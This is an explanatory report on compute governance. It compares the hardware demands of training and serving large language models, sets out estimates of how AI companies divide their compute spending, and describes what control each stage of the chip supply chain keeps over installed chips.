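# Oversight of AI Inference Infrastructure and the Tools Built for Training Compute

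## How AI systems are trained and served, and how compute came to be governed

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Training is the computation that sets the weights. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model on new input without changing the weights. A company that runs inference at scale, for customers or for its own staff, is serving the model. Training and inference both run on AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks. The main kinds are graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), and large data centres hold thousands of them.

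Since 2022, governments have used these chips to gain some control over AI. The United States restricts who may buy the best ones. The European Union imposes extra duties on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Researchers call this compute governance, where "compute" means processing capacity or the amount of processing done. Its designers were mostly thinking about training, and how much of it works for serving depends on what the chips do in each job.

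### A training step

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each training step uses a batch of text, possibly millions of tokens. In the forward pass, the chips run the batch through the model layer by layer, and at every position the model outputs a probability for each token that might come next. The text already contains the actual next token, so the software can score the predictions. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and calculates how much a small increase in each weight would improve or worsen the score. The software uses these values, called the gradient, to adjust the weights, then starts on the next batch.

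Nearly all of this is matrix multiplication, so the arithmetic is easy to count. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. In the forward pass each parameter costs 2 FLOP per token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass needs two matrix products for every one in the forward pass: one yields the gradient for the layer's own weights, and the other carries the error back to the layer before. That makes 4 more. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, derives the total in this way. For N parameters and D tokens:

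Training compute ≈ 6 × N × D FLOP

EleutherAI's *Transformer Math* gives the same split and credits the formula to papers from OpenAI and DeepMind, which also tested it experimentally. Under the formula, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a bit over half the EU's threshold for extra duties. The formula leaves out part of the compute used by attention, the operation that lets each token draw on the tokens before it. For a typical large design, the textbook's estimate is that this part exceeds the rest of the compute only when the text is longer than roughly 64,000 tokens.

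Developers spread training over many chips. Usually, several copies of the model each process a share of the batch, and each copy computes its own gradient. *What's the backward-forward FLOP ratio for neural networks* notes that the weights can change only once the gradients for the whole batch have been combined. So the copies exchange and sum their gradients at every step, then all apply the same update. A gradient has one entry per weight, so a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, produces about 200 gigabytes of gradients per copy at every step, for weeks. This is why training needs a very high-bandwidth interconnect (the network between the chips), and why developers have preferred to put the chips close together. Training also keeps the arithmetic units busy, because a chip that has fetched a weight from memory can use it on thousands of tokens at once.

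### A serving request

A served model handles a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, the chips process the whole prompt in parallel, much like a forward pass in training. In the second, called decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through the model. To avoid recomputing everything for the earlier tokens at each pass, the software stores the intermediate results that later tokens will need, known as attention keys and values, in a KV cache.

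There is no backward pass, so only the first 2 FLOP of the 6 remain:

Serving compute ≈ 2 × N FLOP per token

By these two formulas, serving a model has used as much arithmetic as training it once the model has processed three tokens in service for every token of training text. In the example above, that is 30 trillion tokens. A service with many millions of users can process that many, but a single stream at 100 tokens a second would need about 9,500 years.

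Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains alternative blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts (Ma and Patterson, 2026, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*). For such a model, N in both formulas is the number of active parameters, those that a given token passes through, although memory still has to hold all the parameters.

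The main limit on decode is how fast the chip can read its memory. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* gives the example of Google's TPU v5e, which can do about 197 trillion operations per second but read only about 820 billion bytes per second from its main memory. That is about 240 operations for every byte. A weight stored in 16 bits takes up two bytes and is used in two operations per token, or one operation per byte. To keep its arithmetic units fully occupied, the chip therefore has to apply each weight it reads to about 240 tokens. A prompt of ordinary length supplies that many in prefill, but in decode each request supplies only one token per step, so the operator needs about 240 requests running at once.

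Each of those requests needs its own KV cache. In the same chapter's example, the weights of Llama 2 13B, a small model by current standards, fill 26 gigabytes. The cache for one conversation of 8,192 tokens fills 6.7 gigabytes, so four conversations take up more memory than the model, and eight TPU v5e chips run out of memory beyond about 16 conversations. Newer designs shrink the cache, and with a cache a fifth of the size, the same eight chips could handle 64 conversations. Bulk jobs, where no user is waiting, also allow larger batches. But memory bandwidth limits the reading of caches at any batch size, since no two requests share a cache. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) concludes that most of the arithmetic units on a data-centre GPU sit idle during decode.

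Training and serving also place different demands on the network. Before language models, according to Ma and Patterson, inference in data centres usually ran on one chip, while training needed a supercomputer. Leading models no longer fit on one chip, so serving them also takes a group of linked chips. The messages between these chips are small and frequent, and delay matters more than bandwidth. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* reaches the same conclusion for fast serving, though *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) still lists high-bandwidth links as a basic requirement for serving. The more important difference for governance is that copies of a model in training must exchange gradients at every step, while copies in service have no comparable data to exchange and can each run in a different country.

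Real workloads are more complicated than this, partly because in reinforcement learning a model generates many outputs (rollouts) during training. Still, this outline is enough to understand the policy.

### Why policy settled on training compute

The United States made the first big intervention in October 2022, when it barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese organisations. A year later, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act then set its own threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. The Trump administration revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

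*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a paper by 19 authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, sets out the reasoning at length. It argues that compute matters because models improved predictably as training compute grew, and the amount used to train notable models had doubled about every six months, growing 350-million-fold in 13 years. It also argues that three properties make compute governable, unlike data, algorithms or model weights, and that a supply chain with very few firms at its key steps strengthens all three.

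Compute is detectable because frontier training takes thousands of chips in one place. Sastry and colleagues cite an Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips that would draw more than 25 megawatts before counting storage and cooling. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user and a chip busy with one job is not available for another, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. It is quantifiable because one can count chips, look up their speed and work out how much computation a run needed. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the European Commission accepts either tracking GPU use or calculating the amount from the model's architecture. The 6ND formula is the simplest version of that calculation.

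These claims are weaker than they look, even for training. Finding a data centre does not reveal what runs inside it, as Sastry and colleagues concede. Quantifiability has mostly meant that developers can count their own FLOP. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on self-reported figures and that none had an independent technical way to check them. A FLOP count also does not measure danger. The Commission uses training compute for lack of a better measure, and calls it an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" (quoted in Slaughter and May, *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*).

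Sastry and colleagues focused on training rather than serving because a single training job is much larger. Training a frontier model takes a huge cluster, while running one copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips, and a regulator has little hope of finding every such copy once the weights are public or stolen. They held this view even though they believed most AI compute already went to inference, based on company estimates from around 2019 to 2021 that are too old to describe the present. They added that harm need not grow with the scale of use. A model that designs a new pathogen has to do it only once, and a model could cause severe damage from inside the company that built it, without any public release.

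This is a good argument against relying on deployment rules alone, but it does not show that large serving fleets cannot be overseen. The paper does not claim this, and it acknowledges in a footnote that compute governance could still help detect who has the largest inference capacity.

When chips are used to serve a model, the data centres behind a mass-market service are detectable, but a single copy running on a few dozen chips is not. Chips are excludable whatever they run, but if anyone can download a model's weights (an open-weight model), a user shut out by one provider can take the same model to another.

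Inference compute is quantifiable, since the hardware is as countable as it is for training and each token takes about 2N FLOP, but it is unclear what a regulator could learn from the total. The FLOP count of a finished training run describes the model, whereas a year of serving FLOP mainly reflects how popular the model was, except where the operator spends extra compute on improving each answer, a practice known as inference scaling.

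### The tools, and the question

Seven kinds of tool recur in the laws and proposals:

- Training-compute thresholds attach legal duties to a model, or to its developer, above a set number of training FLOP.
- Reporting rules oblige developers or data-centre owners to tell a government about large training runs or large clusters.
- Customer checks, or know-your-customer rules (KYC), oblige a company that rents out chips to establish who is renting them.
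- Export controls forbid the sale of chips above a set performance to certain countries or buyers.
- On-chip mechanisms would count, limit or block computation from within the chip.
- Workload monitoring infers what kind of job is running from signals such as power draw and network traffic.
- Verification lets one party check what another claims about its compute, for instance by running a sample of the work again.

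Which of these depend on the job being training, and which only on the chips?

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) calls present-day compute governance "a governance of training". The description clearly fits thresholds, which lawmakers cannot state without mentioning training, but it fits export controls poorly. Those controls restrict chips by performance, which is the same whether the buyer intends to use them for training or serving.

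The other tools are harder to classify. Reporting under Executive Order 14110 came in two forms, one tied to training runs and one to any cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second with fast enough networking. The cluster rule was written with training in mind, but it would have covered a big enough serving fleet. Ansari points out that customer checks, which look like a rule about chips, face different conditions in training and serving. A provider checking training customers deals with a few large clients on long contracts, while serving involves a very large number of small requests, many of them sent by software. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that compute providers keep records on their customers and verify what they do, but it left services that offer ready-made models out of its definition of a compute provider. A check on those terms reaches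 the AI company that rents the chips but not the people who use its model, because they are not the cloud provider's customers.

Workload monitoring that recognises training has to distinguish it from other workloads, including serving. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) suggests using internet traffic as one signal, because serving clusters need constant traffic to reach their users, while training clusters usually read data stored on site. A cluster that serves a model only to a company's own researchers might not show that traffic.

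The same article describes a control built into the hardware by the manufacturer, which would give export chips fast connections to only a small number of other chips. Nobody made such a chip at the time. The aim was to make large systems harder to train and deploy. The limit could work well against training, because copies of the model must exchange gradients, but it would probably do much less against serving unless the group of connected chips were too small to hold one copy of the model.

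## Measurements of how far training and serving share hardware

How much a training-era tool misses depends on how AI companies use their chips. There are four main uses: final training runs for released models, the experiments leading up to those runs, their own staff's use of finished models, and serving customers. Companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute among these. Outsiders have gathered partial figures from press reports and, since January 2026, from the documents AI companies must publish before selling shares to the public. Nearly all of these figures are in dollars, not FLOP.

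### How companies divide their spending

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated how OpenAI divided its compute spending in 2024. It started from reports in The Information and The New York Times that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference, and $1 billion on research compute, which was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI put total research and development (R&D) compute spending at about $5 billion. It estimated that the final training runs of the models released from spring 2024 to spring 2025, including GPT-4.5, would have cost about $500 million, roughly a tenth of the R&D total. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data and basic research.

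The balance had changed by 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) concludes, again from reported figures, that OpenAI divided its compute that year roughly evenly between R&D and inference. The dollar amounts are consistent with that split. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and Epoch AI elsewhere gives a projection of about $9 billion for R&D. That leaves about $7 billion for inference, four times as much as in 2024, while R&D spending nearly doubled. The agreement is only weak support for the estimate, since these numbers may all come from the same few press reports.

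Epoch AI also used figures from The Information for Anthropic. The newspaper reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, which Epoch AI took to mean all R&D compute. The newspaper also reported revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, which puts the cost of providing the service at $2.7 billion. Epoch AI counted all of that as inference. The total of $6.8 billion is close to the $7.3 billion of compute and infrastructure spending that Anthropic has since recorded for 2025, as Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports, though the company may define the category differently.

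That number comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* used the filing to break down the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026, which totaled $8.95 billion. Anthropic booked $2.38 billion of this as cost of revenue, which is the cost of running Claude for paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimated that free access to Claude cost at most another $640 million, and assigned the remaining $5.93 billion to training, research and internal use.

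| Company and period | Compute spending | Share spent on serving customers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $6.8 billion | about 26% | press reports |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $16.3 billion | roughly half | press reports |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.33 billion | at most 44% | company filing |
| Anthropic, all of 2025 | about $6.8 billion | about 40% | press reports |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | at most 27% (34% with free users) | company filing |

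The two companies moved in opposite directions, which counts against the expectation that serving will steadily take over. Anthropic's serving share fell while its revenue rose 14-fold. One reason is that it could not get enough chips. Anthropic told investors that customer demand had consistently exceeded its available compute, and Tom's Hardware infers that short supply held serving costs down. The low serving share may therefore reflect a decision to keep chips for research while customers waited, rather than a lack of customers. It may also have been temporary. Anthropic's compute bill for the first nine months of 2026 was $18.8 billion, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*, so the third quarter cost more than the first half. About $5 billion of that went on short-term capacity, which Anthropic buys when demand exceeds its long-term contracts.

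OpenAI is not unusual in spending so little on final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the estimate for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. For each model released in the matching period, Denain and Wu took an estimate of its training FLOP and converted it to dollars:

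Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. Denain and Wu assumed Nvidia's H800 chip, which has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, a run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 6.7 million GPU-hours and cost about $13.5 million. They varied utilisation and price over plausible ranges and found that final runs made up 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

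The MiniMax result depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to about 12%. The dollar figures also understate the final runs' share of computation. Experiments fail, wait for each other and need debugging, so a dollar spent on them buys fewer FLOP than a dollar spent on a well-prepared final run.

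Still, the gap between final runs and all R&D is wide enough to explain why people disagree about whether serving outweighs training. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord wrote in October 2025 that major AI companies were already starting to spend more compute on serving than on training, but he gave no figures. In 2024, OpenAI spent more on serving ($1.8 billion) than on final training runs ($0.5 billion), but far less than on all R&D. Some older percentages measure different things. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites Google's report that inference took 60% of its machine-learning energy between 2019 and 2021, and a 65% share that Meta reported in 2022. Google's figure covers all of its machine learning and predates ChatGPT.

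### Moving chips from one job to another

None of these percentages refers to a fixed set of machines. Anthropic told investors that it runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and CNN Chile reports that it assigns capacity where it is most productive. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* describes in-house software that spreads the work over Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. When Anthropic announced a deal with Google and the chip company Broadcom, it said it trains and runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs.

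An operator can switch chips from training to serving without changing the hardware. The operator stops the training program, saves its state so the run can resume later, loads a finished model's weights into the chips' memory, and starts the program that answers requests. Switching from serving to training works equally well if the network between the chips is fast enough.

OpenAI seems to have made such a switch in a hurry in March 2025, when a new image-generation feature brought ChatGPT a surge of users. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted borrowing compute from the research division and slowing the release of new features, according to the UncoverAlpha newsletter's *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over*. This is thin evidence for the details, but one would expect a company with a single pool of chips to do this.

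A whole data centre can also change use. Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, built Colossus 1 to train its Grok models and leased it to Anthropic in 2026. Tom's Hardware attributes the change to the facility's mix of chip generations. In training, all copies of the model must finish a step before any can start the next, so the faster chips wait for the slower ones. Copies in service do not wait for each other, so the mix does little harm. On this account, Anthropic wanted the site for inference. *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026), an analysis by the market-research firm IDC, instead describes the deal as covering more than 300 megawatts and about 220,000 Nvidia GPUs for both training and inference. Published accounts therefore disagree about what one of the best-known AI data centres runs.

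Some serving capacity is harder to reassign. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer Claude through their own cloud services, and Epoch AI notes that a developer may lack operational control over the chips behind such services and so may be unable to switch them to research. It estimates that these chips made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. For the rest of the compute, a government that registered a site as a "training cluster" or a "serving cluster" would be recording only its use at the time.

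### Inference inside training

Even an observer who knew which program each chip was running would have trouble classifying reinforcement learning as training or serving. Developers use it after pre-training, the initial training on text, mostly to improve a model's reasoning. The model receives a problem, such as a programming task with tests attached, and generates many attempts at it, called rollouts. Software scores the rollouts. A training step then adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely, and the updated model starts on the next batch. While generating rollouts, the model runs with fixed weights and produces one token at a time, exactly as it would for a customer.

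Whether inference is most of the work in reinforcement learning, as people often say, depends on how the work is measured. For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes about 2N FLOP and learning from it takes about 6N, so generation is about a quarter of the arithmetic if the developer learns from every rollout.

Generation takes a larger share of chip time than of FLOP, because decoding leaves most of the arithmetic units idle. If generation achieves 5% of the chips' peak speed and the training step achieves 30%, generation takes two-thirds of the chip time (2 ÷ 0.05 = 40, against 6 ÷ 0.30 = 20). Its share is higher still if the developer discards some rollouts without learning from them. "Mostly inference" is therefore a plausible description of chip time but a doubtful one of FLOP.

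The two utilisation figures in this example are only illustrative. Denain and Wu also assume that reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pre-training because it is "inference-heavy", but they put its utilisation at 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. Readers can only guess the share of rollouts in a frontier model's training.

The share has probably been growing, whatever its current size. Ord points out that when developers began to scale up reinforcement learning in late 2024, it used so little compute compared with pre-training that they could increase it tenfold or more before doubling a model's total training compute. The chips that generate rollouts can also be separate from those that update the weights. They need updated weights periodically, but they do not have to exchange gradients with one another at every step. To an outside observer,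 much of a training run can therefore look like serving.

R&D budgets contain other inference too. Developers run existing models to produce synthetic training data, and their staff use those models to write code. Tom's Hardware's figure of $5.93 billion for Anthropic combines training, research and internal use, so inference of all kinds must take a larger share of Anthropic's compute than serving customers does. The published figures do not show how much larger.

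### Where the hardware differs

The biggest physical difference between training and serving hardware is in the network. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, calculate the bandwidth each needs for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. Its gradients fill about 1.3 terabytes. Every training node (a group of tightly linked chips) has to send and receive that much at each step, so with ten-second steps it needs a connection on the order of 10¹¹ bytes per second. A serving node sends and receives only text. If it has 72 GPUs, each handling 10,000 tokens a second at two bytes per token, it needs about 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes per second, roughly 1/100,000 of what the training node needs.

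In their small experiment, on two nodes with two GPUs each, traffic between the nodes averaged about 1 gigabyte per second during training and about 10 kilobytes per second during inference, a similar ratio. The models were much smaller than frontier models and the hardware was old, so the ratio matters more than the absolute values.

Serving copies of a model need little communication with each other, so a company can spread them over smaller sites near its users. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon for up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity "to train and run Claude" included an expansion of inference in Asia and Europe. Scattered sites like these are no use for a frontier pre-training run unless the developer can reduce how often they need to synchronise.

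The trend toward running the two phases of serving on separate chips narrows the gap between the network speeds that serving and training need. Prefill, the reading of the prompt, is limited by arithmetic, while decode, the writing of the answer, is limited by memory bandwidth, so an operator can choose different hardware for each. The prefill chips must then send the KV cache to the decode chips. For a single long conversation with Llama 2 13B, that cache is 6.7 gigabytes, thousands of times the 1.4 megabytes that a serving node exchanges each second in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's calculation, which assumes that each node handles its requests from start to finish. An operator who splits the phases between nodes needs a much faster network.

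Some chips, such as Amazon's Inferentia line and the start-up Groq's processors, are designed only for running models, not training them. If most serving moved to such chips, a regulator could tell a lot from the hardware about whether it was being used for training or serving. Anthropic's contracts show no sign of this shift. The deals that Tom's Hardware lists, worth around $800 billion over the next decade, are for TPUs, Nvidia and AMD GPUs, and Amazon capacity that includes Trainium, a chip named after training that Anthropic also uses for serving. This evidence is not conclusive, because a product family can include versions better suited to one job and the Amazon contract is not broken down by chip.

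General-purpose hardware is also improving faster at serving than its arithmetic speed suggests. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long, multi-step tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. A government that counted chips by peak FLOP, as export and cluster-reporting rules have tended to do, would have missed more than half of the growth in serving capacity.

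### When serving overtakes the training run

The compute used to serve a model matches that of its final training run after three served tokens for every token of training text. For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, that is 30 trillion served tokens. A service that processes a trillion tokens a day reaches that total in 30 days.

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* cites an older real-world rate, Altman's statement that OpenAI was generating around 100 billion tokens a day. At that rate the same model would need 300 days. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues make a similar calculation for BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter open-weight model from 2022, and find that about 137 million requests would emit as much carbon as its training did. A service with billions of requests a day would pass that number within hours.

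The 30-day figure depends heavily on what one counts. If the final run is a tenth of the R&D compute behind the model, as in OpenAI's 2024 spending, serving takes 300 days to match the whole effort, and by then the developer may well have replaced the model. If one counts chip time and serving achieves a third of the utilisation of training, the figure falls to 10 days. Long conversations also shorten the time, because attention adds computation per token that grows with the length of the text, as Ellis-Mohr and colleagues show in their fuller version of the formula.

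Epoch AI argues that developers have a reason to split compute roughly evenly between training and serving. A developer can often get the same performance by training a model for longer or by using more compute each time it runs. If the developer can trade one for the other freely, it minimizes total compute by using comparable amounts for each. OpenAI's even split in 2025 fits this argument if "training" includes all R&D. Anthropic's split in 2026 does not, although a company that is short of chips and expects its next model to earn far more than its current one has good reason to depart from an even split.

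### Gaps in the figures

Comparisons between companies are less reliable than they appear in the table because the companies account for compute differently. When customers use Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic pays for the compute and includes it in its costs. When customers used OpenAI's models through Microsoft before 2026, OpenAI received 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the compute, so that serving is probably missing from its totals. Epoch AI thinks the missing compute could have equalled up to about a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Including that much would raise OpenAI's serving share for 2025 from about half to about 60%.

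Google and Meta are harder still to measure because both run frontier AI labs inside companies that also use AI chips for advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, cloud rentals. Epoch AI gives only a wide range for Google DeepMind's total compute at the end of 2025, from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many Nvidia H100 chips). It does not divide the total between training and serving.

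Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so the split at OpenAI and Anthropic is weak evidence of how everyone else was using their chips. An inspector also cannot determine from half-yearly spending totals what a particular data centre was running on a particular day.

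## Data on who makes, owns and rents the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. They rent the rest from cloud companies, which buy most of their chips from a handful of designers. Those designers depend on an even smaller number of manufacturers. Any company in this chain can refuse to supply the next one, but once a chip is serving a model, its manufacturer can do nothing about it and its designer can do little.

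### Making the chips

The chip supply chain has the fewest suppliers at its start. Factories print circuits onto silicon with light, and the finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Taiwan's TSMC uses these machines to make the leading chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Sastry and colleagues relied on this concentration to argue that compute can be governed.

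AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor and holds the weights and the KV caches. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it. Decode is limited mainly by how fast memory can be read, so an HBM shortage hurts serving in particular. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026, mainly because of multiyear memory contracts. Anyone who wants to build a competing serving chip has to find memory that Nvidia has not already reserved.

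ASML can withhold parts and maintenance from a factory that already has its machines, so it keeps some control over future chips. But ASML, TSMC and the memory makers cannot switch off a finished chip or find out what it is running.

### Designing and selling them

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Nvidia chips provide most of the world's AI compute. For the quarter ending 26 July 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion, of which $89.0 billion came from data centres. In the next quarter, according to Tom's Hardware, data centres brought in $107.6 billion of the company's $115.8 billion revenue.

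Revenue is a poor measure of computing power because Google mostly uses its own chips, without paying Nvidia's prices for them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have delivered, and converts them to H100-equivalents by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The total was about 20 million by the end of 2025, of which Google's TPUs made up almost 4 million, or about a fifth. The estimates are rough, with 90% ranges that typically span a factor of two. They also leave out gaming cards and smaller designers such as Groq, and peak arithmetic speed is a weak guide to decode speed, so each designer's share of serving capacity could differ considerably from its share of this total.

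Nvidia's power over buyers comes partly from scarcity. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, expects revenue to grow by about 70% in the fiscal year ending in January 2028, while customers' forecasts imply it will double, according to SiliconANGLE. Some customers will have to wait, and Nvidia has a large say in which ones. The US Department of Justice has been looking into how it uses this position. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?*, which relays a Reuters report, describes questions about whether Nvidia unfairly offered more AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. (Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its engineers in 2025.) A seller clearly could do this during a shortage, though an inquiry does not establish wrongdoing.

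Nvidia can have difficulty refusing a particular user because it often sells through intermediaries. Its direct customers include distributors and companies that assemble servers for others, according to Nvidia's *Segment Information*. A single direct customer accounted for 22% of revenue in fiscal 2026. Nvidia may know which assembler bought a chip without knowing which company will run models on it.

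After selling a chip, Nvidia still writes its firmware (the software built into the hardware) and the drivers that let other programs use it. Nvidia can issue an update that adds a restriction, but somebody has to install it. An owner who objects can keep the old version, but will miss bug fixes and, eventually, support for newer models. The designer could stop a chip against its owner's wishes only if it had built the chip to require regular authorisation.

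### Owners and tenants

Most AI chips belong to hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter of the world total, roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, and the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5%. That leaves about 24%, or nearly 5 million H100-equivalents, for everyone else. SpaceXAI and CoreWeave, a specialist AI cloud company, hold some of this, but Epoch AI has no full breakdown.

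Nvidia's latest sales suggest that chip ownership may be spreading again. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products in the quarter to October 2026, up 71% in a year, while other customers bought $47.5 billion, up 195%. Those growth rates imply that the hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell from about 69% to 56%. These figures do not contradict Epoch AI's, which cover all the chips sold over several years, including the hyperscalers' own designs. Many of the other customers are also cloud companies, so a regulator might have to deal with fifteen large companies that rent out chips instead of five, but not thousands.

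OpenAI and Anthropic are the most important renters. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million, by Epoch AI's median estimates. OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Rental arrangements have since become more complicated, with SpaceX now renting chips to both Google and Anthropic, which compete with its own AI division. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Microsoft gets some of its capacity from smaller clouds and rents it to its own customers, and Meta rents from Google and CoreWeave.

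A company that rents out chips has more control over a running service than anyone earlier in the supply chain. It can stop the service by cutting off the power or network, or by closing the customer's account. It can see who the customer is and how much capacity the customer uses, though not necessarily what the customer's users are asking. In practice, contracts limit this control. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI mostly rents on long-term contracts, so a provider that ended one early would probably face a lawsuit and lose one of its largest customers.

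| Stage | Main companies | Power over new supply | Power over a chip already serving a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML | Refuse to sell or maintain machines | None |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Refuse a designer's order | None |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Refuse or ration memory | None |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | Refuse a sale or reduce an allocation | Withhold updates, support and replacements |
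| Data-centre ownership | Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Oracle | Decline to build or lease out capacity | Cut power or network, measure electricity and traffic |
| Cloud rental | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave | Refuse a rental | End the rental, see who the customer is and how much it uses |

Public data are better on who owns the chips than on where they are. Epoch AI's list of large AI data centres covered only a minority of the world's estimated AI compute in early 2026. A government that wanted to inspect sites, or check a compute provider's claims about them, would need information from the companies.

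### New chips and installed chips

The companies at the first three stages in the table have power only over new supply. That power matters a great deal because the world's stock of chips is growing so quickly that a company needs new ones to keep up. World capacity in 8-bit operations has been growing about 2.6-fold a year, by the Epoch AI estimate given earlier. If a company had kept pace with that growth and then lost access to new chips, after one year it would have 38% of the capacity it had expected (1 ÷ 2.6), and after two years 15%. Its chance of training a competitive frontier model would shrink as a result.

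But it could keep serving everything it was serving when the sales stopped. Epoch AI expects AI chips to last several years and thinks many of those sold in 2023 or earlier are still in service. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, brought in less than 10% of the company's AI revenue by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). That drop in revenue share did not reduce the number of H100s already in data centres.

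A fleet of old chips that would be small for frontier training by 2026 standards could still run a national chatbot. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the researchers Grunewald and Fist that smugglers shipped over 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s to China in 2024, though the true number is very uncertain. If each chip generated only 100 tokens a second, a low figure for a server handling many requests at once, 100,000 of them would produce about 860 billion tokens a day. That is more than six times OpenAI's total output as Altman once gave it, about 100 billion words or 130 billion tokens a day.

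Installed chips also become more useful with age, since developers keep finding ways to fit more ability into a model of a given size. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has 24 gigabytes of memory. Alibaba's Qwen3 30B, released in July 2025, has about 30 billion parameters, which take up roughly 15 gigabytes if compressed to four bits each. So a card sold before ChatGPT existed can run a model that scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark score, in Epoch AI's 2025 data. OpenAI's o1, the leading reasoning model of December 2024, scored 52. Compression can reduce a model's accuracy somewhat. Chip sellers had no opportunity to intervene in this improvement because it required no new chips.

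### Where control runs out

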